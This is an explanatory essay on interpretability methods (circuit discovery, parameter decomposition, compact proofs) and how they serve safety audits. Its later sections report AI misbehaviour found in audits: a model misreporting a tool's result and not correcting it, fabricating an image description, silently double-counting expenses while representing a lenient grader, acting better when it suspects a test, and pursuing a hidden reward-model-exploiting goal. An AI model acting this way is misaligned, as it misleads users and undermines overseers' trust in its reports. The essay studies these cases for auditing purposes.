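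The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations of different prompts. If one prompt needs pieces A and B and another needs B and C, the set A, B and C should work for both, because C does no harm on the first prompt and A does none on the second. With ordinary per-input circuits, adding one circuit's edges to another may change the answer. The combined set also keeps rare pieces that an average might drop, and the importance values still show which prompts need which pieces.

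Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices and found about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2 per cent, mattered at any one token. Many pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would split them. To test their understanding, they edited a single piece by hand and changed which emoticons the model predicts.

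The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces at each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversarial search for damaging combinations of pieces. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, but 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessary because the worst combinations are extremely rare. Random combinations did much less harm, with a loss of 2.84. Combining pieces from different prompts should therefore usually work, but it isn't guaranteed to. Some pieces also seemed to serve two unrelated computations.

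A list of a model's pieces doesn't explain how they work together, so Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs between the pieces and traced parts of the graphs by hand for a few prompts. The pieces belong to the whole model, but the account of how they interact still comes from individual prompts.

Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model that researchers have decomposed in this way. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed only one of its matrices, and one each in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They tied each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. To check whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to find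 the odd one out. For Gemma, the language model picked correctly 62 per cent of the time with their pieces and 20 per cent of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

Cao and colleagues worked at a larger scale, but they left out VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without it, there is less reason to expect that explanations of separate prompts can be combined.

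They also linked pieces from different matrices in GPT-2 small and recovered steps of the indirect object identification circuit, including pieces that detect the repeated name and pass this information to an S-inhibition head. They score a link by multiplying a fixed weight between two pieces by a measure of how strongly the first is active when the second is in use. Expected residual attribution has the same form, so this score should also miss a piece that works by keeping another switched off.

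## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Researchers who group prompts by their circuits usually infer that if two prompts have different circuits, the model computes their answers differently. This inference holds only if the circuit search returns similar circuits whenever the mechanism is the same. Several experiments from 2026 show that common search methods don't do this reliably.

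### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should output the target because it followed the same five words earlier. In the corrupted prompts, random words replace the repeated ones, so there is nothing to copy.

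They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training data are public, so they could count how often each word occurs in them. They made one set of prompts for each of four frequency bands, with matched word lengths, and a fifth set that mixed words from all four. They ran ACDC on three independent samples of prompts for each model and set, which gave 75 circuits.

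The circuits differed slightly by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits from different bands. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models, too consistent to be chance. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. But drawing a new sample from the same band changed the circuits far more than switching bands did, so the circuit differences alone don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

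The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In the largest model, they answered on average 88 per cent of prompts correctly on their own sets and 86 per cent on the others. However, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92 per cent right on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72 per cent right on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the bigger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. They repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger. The asymmetry reversed there in four of the five models, which fits their explanation.

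They next looked at the strict core, the edges shared by all five circuits. In the largest model, it recovered only 14 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other sets. The ratio of these gains, called the transfer efficiency, is 0.97. It would be much lower if the added edges helped only on their own band. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five circuits, closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest, which often fails at the task anyway.

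A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for the edges' own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the ablation caused it, because it disappeared when they set the other edges to zero. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. When they replaced activations with averages, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

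In their last test, an interchange intervention, they copied the model's residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a run on another prompt and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the figures come from the layer where the intervention worked best, usually near the end of the model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then the model has probably worked out the answer, so two different mechanisms that write the answer in the same form would also pass the test.

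Bayat Makou and colleagues found one real effect of word frequency. The models' answers settle 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common ones. The researchers don't know why. Whether this counts as a different mechanism depends on whether the explanation is supposed to cover timing as well as the route information takes.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

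These accuracy figures come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation is more lenient and keeps every outgoing edge of each selected edge's source node. If the search selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation corrupts the other 99, while source-level evaluation leaves all 100 intact.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the largest gap in Pythia-1.4B, where the strict core answered about 12 per cent of prompts correctly at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level. In the smallest model the gap was 22 percentage points.

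Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to find which heads and MLPs matter, but it compares circuits poorly because two circuits with the same nodes will score the same even if they share no edges. It can also make an incomplete list of edges look like a complete explanation.

### A control with two known mechanisms

The tests may have found no functional difference between the bands because they can't detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or answer instead from a table memorised in training.

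Seven of the models learned both rules. In six, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different parts of these six models. They then ran the same searches and comparisons as before.

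| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |
| Copying and memorised table | 0.789 | 0.211 | −0.06 |

In the control, edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. But this was an easy case, because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLPs. It doesn't show that the tests would separate two mechanisms that share most of their heads, as the IOI variants seem to.

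The main experiment has other limits. It covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. Its circuits don't specify token positions, so a circuit could transfer even if the two bands used the same edge at different positions. The transfer test could also miss a specialised effect smaller than about 1 to 3 points, depending on the model. Most importantly, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose sequence copying because it needs only one mechanism. Their experiment shows that one mechanism can produce many circuits, but not how often this explains the differences researchers find in other tasks.

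### How one mechanism produces many circuits

Suppose a model has two edges, A and B, and either is enough to produce the answer. If ACDC tests A first, deleting it doesn't change the answer, because B still works. ACDC therefore removes A and keeps B, which is now essential. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. The two searches return circuits with no edges in common, although the model and the prompts are identical.

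Chen and colleagues showed that the order of testing in practice changes which circuit ACDC finds. ACDC examines the heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary because these heads work in parallel. When Chen and colleagues shuffled this order on IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and had 302 in common.

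With real data, small differences between samples can have the same effect as changing the order. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that most edges specific to one band ranked near or beyond the cutoff on a separate measure of importance. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in only one of three searches on the same band.

This variation can arise from an unstable search alone, because several small circuits fit the model equally well, or because the model contains several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence of instability and of equally good circuits. To show independent pathways, they would have to ablate several circuits in the same model and see which ones it still works without.

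### Two circuits with 4 per cent overlap

Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that one model contains many nearly separate mechanisms for the same task. They looked for circuits that work with every other edge set to zero, and used optimisation to find them. Each edge e has an adjustable number l<sub>e</sub>, and a function σ converts it into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

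L = L<sub>fidelity</sub> + λ<sub>s</sub>L<sub>sparsity</sub> + λ<sub>c</sub>L<sub>complete</sub> + λ<sub>o</sub>L<sub>overlap</sub>

The fidelity term rewards getting the task right, and the sparsity term penalises every edge kept. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model guessing. The new term penalises edges from a circuit R found earlier:

L<sub>overlap</sub> = (1/|E|) Σ<sub>e∈R</sub> σ(l<sub>e</sub>)

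where |E| is the number of edges in the model. An edge that R already uses therefore costs more to keep than an equally useful new one.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits are only a little more alike than chance would predict. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave an overlap of 18.5 per cent. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

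The first two circuits differ less in their nodes, which overlap by 64.2 per cent, than in their edges. They mostly connect the same heads and MLPs in different ways, so a source-level test would hide much of this difference.

### Whether the model uses the circuits a search finds

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that the different circuits are all active when the model runs normally. A search that can switch 32,491 edges on or off may find a combination that solves the task when all the other edges are set to zero, even if the full model solves it another way.

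One reason to doubt that different circuits mean different mechanisms is that a circuit passes if it prefers the right name to the wrong one, whatever it predicts for the rest of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues tried another optimisation method with two targets. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to prefer the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's whole distribution of predictions. Some of the apparent diversity therefore came from the looser target, although the circuits still varied a lot under the stricter one.

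Removing a circuit from the full model gives another reason to doubt that the two circuits are complete mechanisms running side by side. Removing all 1,158 edges of the first circuit leaves more than 90 per cent of the second circuit's edges in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should keep working. Either the few shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

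The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found has three edges. They run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to attention head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit gets 86.7 per cent of IOI prompts right.

It probably does so by a shortcut. The circuit keeps the input that determines what the head copies but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head spreads its attention evenly. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head works against the right answer. A circuit can therefore pass the test by using a component in a way the model doesn't.

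Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, and Chen and colleagues emphasise that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 per cent, which is hard to explain if the head mainly opposes the right answer.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for IOI as a whole. It did find good circuits for recipient-first and giver-first sentences separately. They take this as evidence that other mechanisms are available. But when every sentence has the same name order, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could pick the right name by its position without detecting which name is repeated.

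They also give a mathematical argument based on the number of possible circuits. For example, GPT-2 small has about 10<sup>1937</sup> possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If we record one number per prompt and can distinguish 100 levels of it, a dataset of 968 prompts has at most 10<sup>1936</sup> distinguishable results, so at least two circuits must give nearly the same results on the whole dataset. This only guarantees that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they also match the model and that the effects of edges approximately add up. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible, but it doesn't identify which circuits the model uses.

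### How the unit and the method change the answer

Whether two prompts seem to share a mechanism also depends on the kind of component used to describe the circuit. Li and Subramani found that most heads and MLPs in a circuit recur across a task's prompts, but few neurons do. So a researcher could use the same prompts and models to argue either that a task has one mechanism or that every prompt has its own.

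High reuse is not good evidence of a shared mechanism if the same parts are important for everything, as the heads and MLPs mostly were. The recurring neurons were more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons. IOI was an exception, since removing its neurons had no effect on accuracy.

Some of the overlap between tasks is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has only 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit with the top 10 per cent of these components has about 23. More than 90 per cent of the components in its EAP-IG circuits are MLPs. Two circuits with 21 MLPs each must share at least 16, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the other three, all heads, attended mainly to the start-of-text token.

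In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific to their task as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt. The test therefore gives little support for using learned features as a compromise between whole components and neurons. It also suggests that two attribution graphs with few features in common are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

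Circuits also depend on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different rule for tracing importance back through the layers, the circuits changed more than they did when the task changed. But with both methods, neurons were much more task-specific than heads and MLPs.

### Consensus across pruning settings

Even with one prompt and one attribution graph, the circuit depends on how much the researcher prunes. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph with B different settings and giving each edge a stability score:

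s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Those with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 are possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

If each setting only adds edges to the previous graph, the consensus is the smallest graph and the other settings contribute nothing. Parekh avoids this by pairing a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold in some settings and doing the reverse in others. One setting keeps nodes that account for 60 per cent of the influence and edges that account for 99 per cent, while another uses 90 per cent for nodes and 95 per cent for edges.

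With nine such settings, graphs of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the union of all nine graphs, yet they held 81 and 89 per cent of the total absolute edge weight. Parekh also copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer. On 20 prompts, this moved the output 57 per cent as far towards that answer as copying every node in the union did. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20 per cent as far.

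This method takes little compute and shows how the circuit depends on one arbitrary choice, the pruning setting. But all the pruned graphs come from the same attribution graph, so any error in that graph can remain at every setting. A consensus edge might also disappear with a different transcoder or a slight change in the prompt's wording. The tests cover only short factual prompts in two small models.

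Researchers can also take a consensus across repeated searches, but requiring every search to agree is often too strict. If a model can use either A or B, some searches will keep A and others B, so requiring unanimity will discard both. That may be why the strict core in Pythia-1.4B performed so badly. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most searches select.

### What transfer can show

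Some of the evidence for mechanistic diversity doesn't depend on overlap, so these results don't undermine it. Rai and colleagues base their strongest claim on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, and the frequency bands showed nothing similar.

Failed transfer is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues allow for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not for how much a new search would change the circuit. A circuit can also fail to transfer because the model uses the same parts in different proportions. Suppose edge A adds 1.0 to the logit difference on one group of prompts and 0.3 on another, while edge B does the reverse. If the circuit can include only one edge, the search selects A for the first group and B for the second. Each circuit has a faithfulness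 of 1.0 / 1.3 = 0.77 on its own group and 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23 on the other. Neither transfers well, although both edges contribute to every answer. If the circuit could include two edges, the search would select both A and B for each group.

Successful transfer doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, because a transfer test keeps an edge and whatever signal it carries on the new prompt. In the IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues traced, the same name mover head received different signals depending on which name came first. An edge-level circuit could contain that head's connections and work on both kinds of sentence without revealing the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to edges between whole components.

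Differences between signals can be misleading too. ACC++ also chooses signals greedily, so small differences between prompts could change its choice. The groups that Franco and colleagues found follow name order consistently in GPT-2 small, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. But the differences between frequency bands were also consistent, and they mattered very little.

### A test for real diversity

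No single comparison separates different mechanisms from different descriptions of one mechanism. A convincing test would combine four kinds of evidence:

1. **Repeated extraction.** Search for circuits on several independent samples from each group of prompts. Circuits from different groups should differ more than circuits from the same group. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest at least three searches per group, and five for models with a billion or more parameters.
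2. **Transfer in both directions.** Test the circuits at edge level and at several sizes, and compare the results with transfer between samples of the same group. If the failure disappears in slightly larger circuits, the groups may differ only in proportions.
3. **Interchange of internal states.** Swap states partway through the computation, before the model has settled on its answer. The prompts should be ones where the suspected mechanisms predict different outputs, as in the experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues on entity binding.
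4. **Controls.** Run the same procedure on a model with known mechanisms, preferably ones that share some components. Run it also on a random split of one group, where it should find no difference.

If circuits differ between groups but transfer well, and the swaps also work, the most likely explanation is that the search chose among equivalent circuits. If transfer works but swapping signals changes how the model answers, the groups probably use the same components to process different information. If circuits fail to transfer at every reasonable circuit size, and swaps behave differently in each group, that would be good evidence of separate mechanisms.

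The full test takes a lot of compute. Finding the 75 copying circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, although the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG is much faster, but in the same experiment its circuits did far worse than ACDC's at the same size. In Pythia-1.4B, they got 2 per cent of prompts right on their own set, compared with 88 per cent for ACDC's.

Name order in GPT-2 small would be a good case for a smaller version of this test. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether one group's circuits work on the other. A researcher could remove the signal that marks "Kelly" as the second item of a pair in giver-first sentences, then remove the more general signals that recipient-first sentences rely on. If each removal harmed performance only on its own name order, the evidence would be of the same kind that established the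 two mechanisms in the control. If both removals harmed performance on both orders, the two groups would look more like two traces of one mechanism.

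## Which explanations a safety audit can use

Even a thorough test for separate mechanisms supports conclusions only about prompts like the ones tested. A safety audit has to support broader claims about what a model will do once many people are using it. Some of these claims are about misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that this kind may be harder to find than expected.

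### From one prompt to every prompt

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications takes the applicant's gender into account. An explanation of the model's decision on one application can show that it used gender in that case, provided an intervention in the original model confirms it. That is enough to refute the claim that the model never uses gender, but not to estimate how often it does. An attribution graph with no gender feature is weak evidence that the model ignored gender, even for that one application, because gender's influence may run through error terms or attention.

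A task-level circuit supports a claim about an average over a dataset. A circuit with no edges that carry gender might recover 95 per cent of the model's average margin and still miss a mechanism that decides a few applications. Neither a task-level circuit nor a per-input circuit can show that the model never uses gender, because that claim covers every possible application.

Testing more prompts helps only up to a point. If gender affects none of 1,000 random applications, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 applications in a million. That limit also doesn't hold for applications worded to trigger a rare mechanism, because they are not a random sample.

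To cover every input without running them all, one has to reason from the weights.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of a model's mechanism to guarantee a minimum for its accuracy. Their models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92 per cent.

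The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact figure but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45.

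They then proved that if a model of this type answers certain simple inputs correctly, it must also answer more complicated ones correctly. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, checking inputs such as [12, 50, 12, 30] and [7, 50, 7, 30] covers the input [12, 50, 7, 30]. The proof takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

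Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. The last number in the input has little effect on how much attention each number gets, so a proof can group many combinations together and use the worst case for each group. One such proof takes about 2<sup>21</sup> operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70 per cent.

Some of this loss comes from worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on a number y. When y is 0, the first part adds 0 to the margin for the right answer and the second adds 3. When y is 1, these amounts are swapped. The total is always 3, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part before taking minimums, which gives the correct total of 3. Without this step, the 70 per cent guarantee would have been 35 per cent.

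The proofs are also a much stricter test than ordinary faithfulness measurements, because a proof has to assume that every unexplained part takes its worst-case value. An explanation therefore can't score well just because its errors happen to cancel on the test prompts.

Under this strict standard, small errors add up. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a margin of 3, and each unexplained part adds something between −1 and 1. With two unexplained parts, the margin is at least 1. With four, it could be as low as −1, so the proof fails, even if the four parts nearly cancel on every real input. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real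 network.

I doubt that compact proofs will soon cover a commercial language model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of more than a fifth, and a proof would have to assume the worst case for all of that error at every layer. An auditor would also need a formal definition of the behaviour, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" and very hard for "deceives the user". Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee doesn't show that the model never fails, because it leaves up to 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered.

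Compact proofs may be more useful for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to assess explanations from any other method, because a tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. The results of Gross and colleagues support this, since among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

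### A misreported tool result

Developers have also used attribution graphs to investigate commercial models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a case in which the model misreported a tool's output.

Automated tests showed that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

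Anthropic traced an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing routes. In one, the model attended to the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. In the other, it attended to an "ends in 91" feature in the user's message, where it had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. The second route determined what the model reported. Anthropic concluded that the report was wrong because the model attended to its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

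The deception features became active only after the model had written "491". Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. For the token after "491", the oracle described an assistant giving a deceptive answer. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it wrote questions such as "hmm, are you sure?". So the model seems to have detected afterwards that its report was false but didn't correct it, which is a problem in itself.

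This is a good use of a per-input explanation, because the auditors wanted to know what caused a particular output. The features alone had suggested deception, and the graph gave the auditors a more specific explanation to consider. But a graph of one transcript doesn't establish that every misreported tool result has the same cause, and it can't rule out deception in other transcripts. To extend the conclusion, the auditors could trace more cases, including some where the tool is wrong about a fact the model couldn't have worked out beforehand. If the model still replaced the tool's result in those cases, the cause would have to be something else.

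For other behaviours, Anthropic relied on features and activation oracles. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to use it. This suggests that the model had guessed the user's native language, but the descriptions don't show the steps from that guess to the reply.

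### What later system cards use

In its later system cards, Anthropic moves towards tools that can process many transcripts. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, the chapter on the model's internals uses sparse autoencoder features, directions in the model's activations and a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. Like an activation oracle, this tool turns internal activity into short descriptions. The chapter doesn't use attribution graphs.

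For Opus 4.8, the researchers selected features for concepts such as cheating, deception and distress, then flagged training transcripts where any of these features was unusually active. In a separate pipeline, they gave a Claude model interpretability tools and had it investigate transcripts that other methods flagged. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 described an image that the user had failed to attach. Its written reasoning didn't mention the missing image, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. This suggests that the model had detected that the image was missing, but it doesn't explain why the model made up a description anyway.

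The July analysis of Claude Opus 5 relied on the natural language autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a Claude investigator looked for transcripts where the tool's descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. In one test, Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions of its activity at that point included the idea that a grader might be lenient, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final answer counted the receipt twice without mentioning the overlap.

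The descriptions show at most what the model was representing, so they don't establish that it left out the note because it expected a lenient grader. To test that claim, one would have to suppress the representation of the grader and see whether the model then included the note, or trace how the representation affected the answer.

Anthropic was still analysing its models' internals in November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, has a section on this analysis. Reading features or descriptions from thousands of transcripts is a different task from working out how a model produced one answer, so the change in tools between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 doesn't show that attribution graphs gave wrong answers.

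### Looking for a hidden goal

Finding an aim that a model has learned to conceal is a more demanding test for auditors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models favour poems that refer to themselves, so it added self-referential lines to its poems.

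The graphs connected this behaviour to features for reward-model biases. These features were active when the model was in its assistant role, even in conversations unrelated to the biases. This is more informative than one graph of one poem because it suggests that the goal had become part of how the model represents its role in general. But the researchers already knew the goal and could choose prompts that would bring it out. The study therefore shows that graphs can help explain a hidden goal, but not that an auditor would find one by using them.

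In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model with the same kind of hidden goal without being told what it was. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and didn't find the goal.

The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result doesn't isolate the value of either. The training data contained documents describing the biases, which made searching it unusually productive. The interpretability tool was a set of features rather than a circuit. An auditor can use a feature to decide what to search for, then confirm the finding without knowing how the model computes its output.

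*AuditBench*, a larger comparison from 2026, used 56 models with implanted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. An automated investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools worked well on their own but didn't make the investigator more successful. A tool can therefore produce the right evidence and still be of little use if the auditor can't pick out that evidence or decide what to test next.

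### Removing an unwanted cue

Task-level circuits are more useful when the auditor suspects that a model relies on the same cue throughout a dataset. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to use gender.

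The researchers found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for the classifier by averaging attribution scores over the training examples. They then read the texts that activated each feature, judged which features related to gender rather than profession, and set those features to zero. The classifier became much better at identifying professions in balanced data. With some retraining, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The method didn't need balanced data, so it is useful when an auditor can recognise an unwanted cue but can't collect enough examples without it.

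Averaging was appropriate here because gender was a cue on every training example. The researchers also needed only the part of the profession-recognition mechanism that carried gender. They could check the edit by testing the classifier on biographies where gender no longer predicted the profession.

Whether it is safe to edit a circuit in a general-purpose model depends on how specific the circuit is to its task. Li and Subramani's circuits of attention heads and MLPs were hardly task-specific, so an auditor who removed a whole component because it appeared in the circuit for an unwanted behaviour would probably damage unrelated abilities. Editing neurons should be safer, and preliminary evidence suggests the same for learned features.

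Even after a precise edit, the auditor has to check that the unwanted behaviour disappears, that other tasks still work, and that the behaviour doesn't return through another route. A route for gender that is inactive in the original classifier could become active after the edit, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, so the auditor has to repeat the search on the edited model.

### When cheaper tests are enough

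Auditors can answer many questions without knowing a model's mechanism. To find out whether the loan model uses gender, an auditor could take 10,000 applications, change only the applicant's gender, and count how many decisions change. This takes less work than tracing circuits and measures the effect the auditor cares about. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can usually show whether the model represents gender at all. *AuditBench* gives this view some experimental support.

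A behavioural test works only if the auditor knows what to vary and the model acts the same way during the test as it will in use. The second condition is increasingly doubtful. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time when asked to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies. The evaluation company Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, partly because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

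Looking inside the model can help with this problem, even without circuits. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic found directions in the activations that distinguish, for example, being tested from having an ordinary conversation. When the researchers suppressed these directions in 200 test scenarios, the model mentioned being in a test less often and behaved worse, with more deception and more cooperation with misuse. This suggests that its good behaviour depends partly on suspecting a test. The researchers didn't have to trace how the suspicion affects any particular answer to find this evidence.

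Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also made the model behave worse, though usually by less. All the interventions reduced the quality of its output, so some of the change in behavior may come from general damage. A more detailed explanation might address this weakness in the evidence, because if researchers could trace the route from "this is a test" to a refusal, they could interrupt only that route.

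Circuits are therefore most useful when an easier test leaves two explanations that call for different responses. A deception probe would probably have flagged the misreported tool result as possible deception, just as the features did. If the model had intended to deceive, the developer would need to look for deception elsewhere. If it had relied on an earlier calculation, training it to report tool results accurately might be enough. Reading the features token by token would have shown that most of the deception-related activity came after the answer, but not where the answer came from.

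### Which prompts to trace

Auditors' conclusions depend on which transcripts they examine, whichever tool they use. They usually start with transcripts that look suspicious, which is a sensible way to find problems but a misleading way to estimate how common those problems are.

Suppose a model uses some unwanted mechanism in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A monitor flags 10 of these and 40 of the other 9,900. An auditor who traces all 50 flagged conversations will find the mechanism in 20 per cent of them, although the true rate is 1 per cent. The auditor will also miss 90 of the 100 cases. If those 90 differ from the 10, perhaps because the mechanism produces more convincing answers in them, even a perfect explanation of every flagged conversation will not show how the mechanism behaves in most of the cases where it occurs.

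Anthropic ran the Opus 5 investigation on transcripts that other monitors had flagged, so its list of recurring themes doesn't show how often those themes occur in ordinary use. Most of these transcripts also came from an earlier version of the model, and the released version may not behave the same way.

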